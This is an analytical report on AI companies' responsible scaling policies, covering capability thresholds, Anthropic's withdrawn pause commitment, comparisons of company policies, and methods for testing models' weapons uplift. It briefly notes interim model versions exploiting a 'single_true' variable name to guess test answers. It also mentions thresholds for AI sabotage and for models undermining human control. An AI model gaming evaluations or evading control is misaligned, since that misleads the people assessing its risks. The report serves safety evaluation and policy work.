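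OpenAI calls its ability criterion a leading indicator and its effect criterion a lagging one. A test of ability can give warning before any speed-up occurs, but it is a proxy, and a model that does well on research tasks may add little in a real laboratory. An observed speed-up is much more direct evidence, but by the time a company is sure of it, the speed-up has been under way for months. Anthropic reduces this delay by counting expected as well as observed progress.

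Developers can't wait to see the effect of a model's weapons capabilities, because that effect would be an attack. AI research also differs from weapons in that the developer is probably the one trying hardest to get the dangerous result. Google argues that other groups are unlikely to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so its own record is useful evidence of what its models make possible. With weapons, an outside attacker might draw out abilities that the developer's testers missed.

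The two kinds of evidence can also diverge. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, even though some parts of the work were being automated. A company that looked only at the overall pace could fail to notice that automation until late.

### Absolute or marginal risk

Whether a model "helps" depends on the baseline for comparison. OpenAI compares help with biology to the tools available in 2021, and help with research to its own researchers' 2024 baseline. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares against a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. Google compares misuse against a world without generative AI.

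These baselines stay fixed so that developers can see small increases in risk add up. Suppose each new model makes an attack 20% more likely to succeed than the previous model did. No single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the chance of success is about six times what it was (1.2^10 ≈ 6.2). A developer that always compared its new model with the latest alternatives would never notice this. Anthropic similarly said it chose a 2023 baseline to understand how much risk current generations of models were creating.

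The case for considering marginal risk, the risk a developer's model adds beyond that of models already available from others, is also strong. If attackers can get the same help from a rival's model that lacks safeguards, withholding a model may deprive users of large benefits and protect hardly anyone. But if every company reasons this way, each can cite the others' models to justify releasing its own while the total risk keeps rising.

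Google and Anthropic deal with this by leaving marginal risk out of most of their thresholds and considering it later, when they decide how to respond to a crossed threshold. This order is better because it keeps a record that the ability is dangerous, even if the company then argues that its own contribution to the risk is small. Anthropic commits to acknowledging significant absolute risk in such cases.

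In the version of its policy that METR compared, Meta based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. The wording leaves unclear whether "uniquely" includes comparison with other companies' models. If it does, a rival's release could keep a Meta model below the threshold without any change in what that model can do.

### Early warnings and the size of the buffer

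An early warning threshold gives a developer time to prepare only if the gap between it and the capability threshold is large enough. That gap, or buffer, has to cover the progress that could happen before the next test, plus the time needed to prepare safeguards. If effective scale-up is a fair measure of the distance to a threshold, the minimum buffer is:

buffer = (yearly growth factor)^(months to cover ÷ 12)

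The table assumes that safeguards take three months to prepare, which is an invented figure.

| Time between tests | Months to cover | Buffer at 9-fold a year | Buffer at 81-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 | 3× | 9× |
| 6 months | 9 | 5.2× | 27× |

Doubling the rate of progress squares the buffer the developer needs. To keep the old buffer, the developer would have to halve the whole period it covers. Testing more often shortens part of that period, but doesn't make the safeguards ready any sooner.

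Anthropic's first policy had a sixfold buffer and called for new tests after at most a fourfold increase in effective compute. A model just outside the buffer at one test could grow fourfold before the next and still have a 1.5-fold margin. That margin lasts a little over two months if effective compute grows 9-fold a year, and about one month if it grows 81-fold.

The buffer proved hard to use. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold margin, and that its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence. It replaced the fixed buffer with the positive argument described earlier and informal forecasts of how test results would improve before the next round. It also lengthened the maximum interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize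 frequent testing over thorough testing. The new approach was more honest about the science, but it gave outsiders no margin to check, and the longer interval made a margin more necessary.

For AI research, the 2025 policy set a checkpoint that was easier to reach than its two full thresholds. A model reached it if it could independently do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic considered falling short of the checkpoint sufficient to rule out both thresholds, and testing for them would begin once a model reached it. The current research threshold has no equivalent, although Anthropic says adding earlier or more easily measured ones may be sensible. OpenAI's High level for self-improvement serves a similar purpose. A model reaches it when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and OpenAI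 wants to have made significant progress on security and safety research by then.

Google places an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical level, to catch models that might reach the level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the threshold. It may also move the threshold when a model has reached it but still seems far from the critical level. That is sensible after a false alarm, but it means Google controls its own warning threshold.

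Google's tracked capability levels, added in April 2026, mark lesser harms that deserve attention for their own sake. One level covers weapons attacks that would be significant but not severe. The other covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that, without further safeguards, Google cannot rule out that they would significantly undermine human control.

### Rewording thresholds as models approach them

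The most serious complaint about thresholds is that they are vague and that companies rewrite them just as their models get close. Anthropic's thresholds for AI research are the best-documented case.

In 2025 Anthropic set the lower of its two research thresholds at a model that could take over the whole job of an entry-level researcher working remotely. On 10 February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling out a crossing was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it published a completely rewritten policy, and the current text has no threshold for an entry-level researcher.

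The higher threshold also changed. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either progress in capabilities or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant progress in capabilities and called the change a clarification.

In July, Anthropic addressed a harder case. Suppose the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to research was 9-fold a year. Without AI tools, progress would now have slowed to 3-fold a year, but with them it stays at 9-fold. AI has doubled the rate, because 9-fold progress would take two years at 3-fold a year, yet nobody outside the company would see any acceleration. Anthropic decided that this case does not cross the threshold. To cross it, progress must now be double both the rate expected without significant AI contributions and the fastest rate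 sustained without them over at least three model generations.

Anthropic reasons that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. If other factors slow progress as much as AI speeds it up, the existing trend may continue. This argument is coherent, but a company in which AI sped up research this much would already depend heavily on it, and progress could accelerate sharply if the other factors stopped slowing it. Anthropic also conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

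Both clarifications resolved an ambiguity by choosing the reading that makes the threshold harder to reach. This doesn't show bad faith. Anthropic recorded and explained the changes, and it didn't abandon the concern behind the entry-level threshold. It had already committed to writing sabotage reports for all frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold, and its current sabotage threshold applies as soon as such harm is plausible. Still, Anthropic decided what the threshold meant while its own model was approaching it. A rewording would be easier to trust if the developer also published whether its current models would cross the threshold under the old text.

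Companies sometimes remove a threshold. OpenAI's first framework had a Critical level for persuasion, but its second dropped the category, saying that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria for severe harm. Mowshowitz found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, arguing that OpenAI still had to do its part even if society also needed to respond. Google still has a threshold for manipulation, so the two companies disagree about whether the danger belongs in such a policy.

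Other changes make the policies more cautious, as with Google's tracked levels, and companies will inevitably reword some thresholds written for abilities that no model yet has. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes, limits these changes by committing signatories to measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. Developers can still revise their tiers if they keep meeting this requirement.

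## Writing the policy that says what a result will trigger

A capability threshold matters only if the company has said what it will do when a model crosses it. Developers write this down before testing because the decision is harder to make fairly afterwards. By then the company has paid for the model, customers are waiting, and the people interpreting the result have reasons to find it less worrying.

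Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) gives three purposes for such policies. A public commitment should push a company to build safeguards quickly, because falling short of its own standard would be embarrassing. It should also give regulators working practices to draw on and help people agree about which risks are real. A substantial voluntary pause in AI development was not a core goal.

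Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) are Karnofsky's main evidence that the push works. Researchers prioritised classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers, largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. The work also needed cooperation across the company, and a publicly declared goal got busy teams to help. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into products and keep them cheap, while other staff handled complaints about wrongly blocked requests and decided whom to exempt. This account comes from the policy's chief advocate, but Karnofsky also doubts whether the goal deserved so much effort.

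Promising safeguards early also has a drawback, because the company has to guess which ones will matter for models nobody has built. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic's security standard drew effort towards protecting model weights and away from unglamorous improvements that would have helped against many threats.

### What a complete policy contains

METR's 2023 proposal had five components. When METR compared twelve company policies in December 2025, it looked for nine elements, including rules for amending the policy.

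| Element | Policies that have it (of 12) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | OpenAI's High and Critical levels |
| Security for model weights | 11 | G42 sets security levels that rise with capability |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | Magic trains models to refuse harmful requests |
| Conditions for stopping deployment | 9 | Amazon withholds a model until it has adequate safeguards |
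| Conditions for stopping development | 8 | Microsoft pauses if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate |
| Full elicitation in tests | 7 | OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds |
| Timing of tests | 9 | Naver aims to test quarterly, or sooner if performance rises sixfold |
| Accountability | 12 | Anthropic commissions a roughly annual review of its compliance |
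| Rules for amendment | 12 | Google reviews its framework at least once a year |

Every company adopted some form of accountability and deployment safeguards, but fewer adopted the elements most likely to delay a product, such as stopping development or testing a model at full strength.

METR checked whether each policy had a clause on each subject, but the clauses vary greatly in strength. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, restricts deployment if it lacks the necessary safeguards and pauses development if it lacks the necessary security. METR also counts NVIDIA as having conditions for stopping development, but the passage it quotes mentions only "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". Even a clause with a numerical threshold can be weak. xAI will deploy a model if its dishonesty rate on MASK, a test of honesty, is below 50%.

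### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy matched more capable models with stricter sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to specify them once it knew more about the models that would need them.

By version 2.2, from May 2025, the policy had a sequence of responses for a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards before Anthropic could provide them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers. If those were inadequate, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the company met the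 security standard.

METR had recommended in 2023 that developers include an exception allowing them to continue scaling if less cautious rivals kept going. A developer using it would first have to exhaust other options, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by GovAI, traces how Anthropic's version grew. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, though it would also press the US government to act. This exception was in a footnote, and it made all of the commitments conditional in principle.

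Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. In the same month, it changed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. Although Anthropic's reasoning was coherent, it relaxed the standard just as it first had to meet it. It reasoned that its weapons threat model involved many people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft.

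### The collective action argument

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem, since overall risk depends on what all the leading developers do. If one of them stops to build safeguards while others continue without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research at the frontier or use its position for the public benefit. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had stopped. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

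Under the original policy, Anthropic had hoped to solve this problem by using a crossed threshold as evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act as well. But the evidence was too ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Meanwhile, US politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth.

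Anthropic also doubted that one company could meet the higher standards. People generally took the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves at the next thresholds. Karnofsky says Anthropic's leaders thought models could well cross those thresholds within two years. RAND, a research organisation, ranks security for model weights on five levels and calls the top level "currently not possible". Karnofsky saw no way to comply in time except to pause, potentially for years, or to slow down almost as much.

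Declaring a threshold crossed could also have led to a pause that badly damaged Anthropic, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. Such pressure is still a serious problem for if-then commitments, because a harsher consequence gives a company more reason to decide that the condition for triggering it has not been met.

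The collective action argument relies on two assumptions that outsiders can dispute. One is that Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would overtake it. Any developer can believe this about itself, and if they all act on it, nobody slows down. The other is that a pause would not change anyone else's behaviour. Karnofsky thinks some close competitors would treat a pause as an opportunity, and that without clear evidence of danger the public would see it as a false alarm. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that could have prompted joint action.

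### What replaced the promise

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4, from July 2026, sets these out for each threshold:

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe |
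| Novel weapons | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with RAND's level 4 security |
| Sabotage | Report on models' capabilities, inclinations and monitoring | Make a strong argument that AI systems will not commit such sabotage |
| Automated AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, test alignment and publish externally reviewed reports | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed users, company insiders and the models themselves |

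RAND's level 4 is meant to stop states from stealing model weights. Under the old policy, Anthropic had presented this kind of security as its own future obligation.

Anthropic sets out more detailed goals in a public Frontier Safety Roadmap. They are not hard commitments, but Anthropic grades its progress publicly and says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. Karnofsky expects achievable goals to motivate staff better than impossible ones. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of the goals by launching its security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Those were easy tests of the new approach, since starting a project is much easier than securing a company against attacks by states.

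The other main addition is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research. For each threat, Anthropic has to present its evidence, describe its safeguards, and estimate the remaining risk. It then assesses the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis.

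Anthropic has to keep to the safeguards it describes in a Risk Report, or record how its practice changed. This gives the report some influence over decisions inside the company. Karnofsky says that after an earlier report on the ASL-3 safeguards, staff considering a change often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update. A Risk Report can conclude that risk is high without forcing a pause. This removes one reason to understate the risk, but it also lets Anthropic carry on after publishing an alarming assessment.

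If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that competitors' models already pose, the report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of its directors. Anthropic must also describe its competitors' capabilities and safeguards and its own efforts to obtain regulation. These requirements keep part of METR's 2023 advice to be open when using the exception, but Anthropic doesn't have to declare that its scaling is no longer safe.

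Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations, both of which involve models that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

- Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
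- Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk.

If a single competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay anything.

Neither promise to delay applies in a close race where some competitors have weak safeguards, which is the situation that motivated the rewrite. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases but has not committed to doing so. The July rewording made the research threshold harder to cross, and so made both promises harder to trigger.

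Other revisions since February changed who can check the reports. In April, Anthropic gave the trust power to request an external review and to approve the reviewers. In July, it stopped giving completely unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance and promised them to at least 200 employees instead. It also promised to disclose every redaction in the public version.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

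The case against Anthropic starts with its description of the old policy, as late as version 2.2, as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without measures that kept risk acceptable. Many people understood this as binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them. Other companies modelled their policies on it. A promise like this is also most valuable when it becomes hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew it when its leaders thought the thresholds that would make it hard to keep might be only two years away.

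Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but wants people to judge each revision on its merits. Karnofsky also argues that waiting until the last possible moment to make the change would have sent a worse signal to other developers. These replies are a reasonable defence against a charge of bad faith, but a weaker answer to people who relied on the promise, because outsiders cannot tell from a general right to amend a policy which parts will last.

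Williams and Freund, writing for themselves rather than for GovAI, at first reacted rather negatively but became more positive. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which would have caused it to fall behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have encouraged it to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and add other measures. They prefer the last option because they think being honest about constraints is better than keeping a commitment the company won't follow. They also note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards.

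They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because a report admitting high risk would attract less attention than a broken promise to pause. They also worry that other companies will weaken their policies without adding similar transparency, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Their case for honesty is persuasive if Anthropic was never likely to pause, which they already believed. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic gave up so much without making less demanding binding commitments instead. Williams and Freund suggest some, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals and board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

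### What a crossed threshold requires of OpenAI and Google

OpenAI still makes a stronger promise on paper. Once a model reaches a High threshold, OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deploying it. At a Critical threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. According to the clauses METR quotes, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet the Critical standard. In August 2026, preliminary evidence suggested that OpenAI's Astra model might be Critical for cyberattacks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) linked this evidence to urgent work on safeguards across all stages of training.

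How much the promise restricts OpenAI depends on the meaning of "sufficiently". OpenAI said its 2025 revision had strengthened this requirement, but the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found it very unclear how much assurance misuse safeguards had to provide. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

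Google acts earlier but commits to less. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. If the model reaches the critical level, they prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards make the risk acceptable. An internal body, which the framework doesn't name, must accept the safety case before Google releases the model. For AI research capabilities, that body must also accept it before any high-risk internal use.

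Google doesn't require this approval for further development, but it does require adequate security. It recommends a security level for each threshold, up to RAND's level 4 for models that can fully automate AI research, but it can accept weaker security if that matches what others use for similar models. It argues that the recommended levels do little for society unless the whole field adopts them, which is similar to Anthropic's collective action argument. Google states conditions for continuing rather than promising to halt, so it would halt only if it decided they hadn't been met.

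### How the policies scored

In a study for SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues tested what such wording commits companies to. They scored twelve policies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the process, with each of the four areas weighted equally. A policy got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% on one it met to the highest standard. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

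Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. G42 scored 24% and Google DeepMind 20%, while Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing clause on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without scientific progress. Governance had the most room for improvement, since the best existing clauses together would have scored 75% there and the median policy scored 20%.

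The study is a useful check on METR's count. No company scored above 50% for having a clear policy on halting development, and eight of the twelve scored 25% or less. No policy defined acceptable risk by combining the probability of harm with its severity.

A company may do less than its policy promises. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share evaluation results. A company could also earn a good score for a threshold set too high to trigger anything. SaferAI helped write G42's policy, which came third, although the researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score. Anthropic's result is out of date because the researchers graded version 2.2 of its policy, and Anthropic has since removed the pause commitments that helped it score 50% on halting.

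The study also covered outside validation of threat models, on which the thresholds, tests and safeguards all depend. Only Anthropic stood out, because it expected audits of its model security to include independent validation of the threat modelling. It made no such commitment for its main risks, such as weapons and automated AI research. Under version 3.4, external reviewers of a Risk Report would also assess the reasoning behind its threat models. But Anthropic has to complete a review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report both covers a model past the research threshold and leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk.

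## Testing whether a model helps people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks

A responsible scaling policy triggers action only after someone produces a test result. For weapons and cyberattacks, evaluators have to estimate how much further an attacker would get with the model than without it. Someone making a biological or chemical weapon still has to work in a laboratory, so evaluators measure how much the model helps that person. Cyberattacks need different tests because they take place on computers, where the model can carry out the steps itself.

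### What each kind of biological test covers

Evaluators start from the step where they expect most attackers to fail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the model released in September, identifies laboratory skill as one of the main obstacles for novices. This includes troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people pick up on the job and rarely write down. OpenAI therefore tests those abilities for its High threshold. It tests biological design for its Critical threshold, because an expert trying to create a new kind of threat would have to invent something.

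| Kind of test | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Whether the model knows the facts and can troubleshoot | Whether a novice would ask the right question or could act on the answer |
| Long computer tasks | Whether the model can complete a stage of design or planning | Whether the result would work in a laboratory |
| Expert red-teaming | How useful specialists find the model across the whole path to a weapon | How much a typical attacker would gain |
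| Planning trials | Whether people write better plans with the model than without it | Whether they could carry out the plans |
| Laboratory trials | Whether people do better practical work with the model | Whether they could obtain materials and complete the whole path |

Developers test biology more thoroughly than chemistry. OpenAI uses its biological results as indicators for both kinds of risk, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. Anthropic has chemistry experts try out its models, but all of its automated weapons tests are biological. Prioritizing biology is reasonable, but these scores could understate the danger of a model that is better at chemistry than at biology.

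### Knowledge questions

OpenAI gave Astra four sets of laboratory questions. For three of them, it set the threshold at the score of an expert at about the 80th percentile. For the fourth, which tested tacit knowledge, it used the score that experts would get if they answered by majority vote.

| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, some with images | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
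| ProtocolQA (errors in published protocols) | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column counts every refusal as a correct answer, which gives an upper bound on Astra's score. Astra often refuses such questions, and a refusal could hide knowledge that an attacker might get some other way. On the tacit knowledge test, whether Astra crosses the threshold depends on how refusals are counted. A developer can reduce the problem by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which it has not trained to refuse. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Anthropic did this for several of its biology tests, although even that version occasionally refused.

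The thresholds also depend heavily on the choice of experts. Astra scored only 7 points higher on TroubleshootingBench than on ProtocolQA, but it passed one and failed the other because the thresholds were almost 18 points apart. One threshold came from 12 experts and the other from 19, so a different group of experts might have produced a different result.

Knowledge questions are most useful when a model does badly, because a model that can't explain what went wrong in an experiment probably can't coach a novice through one. But models no longer do badly on them. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the virology test, where experts averaged 22%. OpenAI thinks two of its four tests may be too saturated to measure further gains, and is considering retiring them.

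Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, so OpenAI treats it as High in biology. OpenAI calls this a precaution and says laboratory studies could change the conclusion.

### Longer tasks on a computer

Making a weapon is a long project, so developers also give models tasks with many stages. Anthropic uses two long virology tasks, in which an agent designs a complex process from start to finish. It considers a score above 0.80 notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks that need both biology and programming, leading models matched or exceeded human experts. To check one result physically, its developers had a laboratory robot follow instructions written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high, and the robot assembled pieces of DNA. Such automation can replace some of the manual skill that novices lack.

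Most of these tasks have no physical check, and an automatic grader can be wrong in either direction. Anthropic plans to drop a test of whether models can design DNA orders that get past DNA synthesis companies' safety screening. Its grader may reject approaches that would work and accept designs that would have no biological effect. OpenAI describes a similar problem in tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. Astra's answer to a comparable task was the first SecureBio had seen receive full credit, but expert reviewers were unsure that it would be practical.

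OpenAI uses four prediction tests based on laboratory data to assess whether a model could help people make novel weapons. Three of the tests are new and use unpublished data. In one test, the model is given measurements for about half of the mutations of a human protein and has to predict how the others will behave. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests, narrowly on one (0.53 against 0.60) and by much more on another (0.45 against 0.75).

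These results are some of the main evidence that Astra is not Critical in biology, but the thresholds have a weak basis. OpenAI found them difficult to set and relied on internal discussion, a survey of 14 outside experts and, for one test, a statistical baseline. The tasks also use harmless biology in place of dangerous design work. OpenAI reasons that a model that performs poorly on a narrow prediction task probably has limited ability to do open-ended design. That is plausible, but a developer can't confirm it without testing the dangerous work itself.

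A retired test shows how a small mistake can spoil this kind of evidence. Models had to pick out which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some interim versions of the model inferred that only one would, because a variable name in the test environment included "single_true".

### Asking experts what the model adds

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to use the model as an attacker would and judge how much it helps. Anthropic asks them to rate this help, called uplift, from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert), and to rate separately how feasible the resulting scenario is.

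The biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median uplift score of 2, which means it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. The chemistry result is hard to use because there were so few reviewers and they disagreed. No expert in Anthropic's tests has yet given any model a 4.

Red-teaming also finds faults that a score doesn't show. Mythos 5.1 made order-of-magnitude errors in scaling, presented guesses as figures, and kept returning to the same design however people prompted it. It overstated how well its plans would work until someone challenged them. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught more of the errors, so the model helps experts more reliably than novices, who may build on a mistake for weeks.

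Anthropic also tested whether a model can replace scarce expertise, which is the criterion in its threshold for novel weapons. Five teams each paired a biologist with a specialist in using language models and had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. The biologists were plant disease specialists in two teams and general microbiologists in the other three.

The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who answered thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic accepts that generalists largely overcame the gap in expertise in this exercise.

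It nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold, citing the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and errors that only an expert would catch. The exercise is some evidence against that conclusion, but not strong evidence, because only five teams took part, the task was defensive, and a plan for protecting crops is far from the complete path in Anthropic's threat model. All the teams also had AI help, so the exercise could not measure how large the gap would have been without it.

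### Uplift trials with written plans and computer tasks

An uplift trial compares people working with an AI model to people working without it. It is the most direct test of whether the model helps, because the comparison group accounts for what people could have found out anyway.

Early trials were small. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no comparable trial for the six other developers it examined.

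A much larger trial appeared in July 2026. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, collected plans from 527 non-experts. The researchers came from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, and they covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons separately. Their design follows the parts of a threat model closely:

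- **Actor:** Participants for the first three domains had taken at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the field. Those in the nuclear part needed no scientific background.
- **Resources:** The imagined attacker had $7,500, or $75,000 in the nuclear scenario.
- **Steps:** Participants received a weapon and a target and had to plan the rest, from acquiring materials onwards.
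- **Harm:** Three scenarios aimed at 100 or more casualties, and the nuclear one involved smuggling material.

One group planned without AI and another planned with a pre-release model. A third planned without AI on the first day and used the model to revise its plans on the second. This design separates the model's help with writing a plan from its help with improving one. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the measure's full range.

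The researchers found material uplift only for radiological weapons. Amazon then trained the model against the dangerous uses the trial had identified and updated its content filters. When Amazon repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

The trial also shows that good answers from a model don't necessarily produce uplift. Experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 69% of chemical cases, but the participants' chemical plans did not improve enough to count as uplift. For biology, the figure was 19%, which is a reason to doubt that biological tests can stand in for chemical ones. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would happen. The attacks in the scenarios were also much smaller than those in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which involves thousands of deaths.

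AI made a much larger difference on computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and design problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with access to several AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

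The models often did better alone than the novices did using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Participants knew which group they were in, a few found benchmark questions online, and only part of the study assigned people at random. These weaknesses could have distorted the size of the effect, but they seem unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

Newer models may help more with planning. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a virology trial in which average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent. People using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, though a plan with four critical errors would probably still fail.

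The comparison group determines what a trial measures. The developer Reflection compared novices using its model Beam with novices using Kimi K3, another company's model, to estimate the marginal risk of releasing Beam. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the trial was small and its result was not statistically significant. Even a larger trial with the same comparison could show only how much Beam adds to what Kimi K3 already offers, not how much either model helps attackers.

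### What happened in the laboratory

The largest laboratory trial so far produced very different results. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no safety classifiers to block answers.

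Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a real laboratory, working on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus. They had no instructions beyond the goal of each task and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which participants had used AI.

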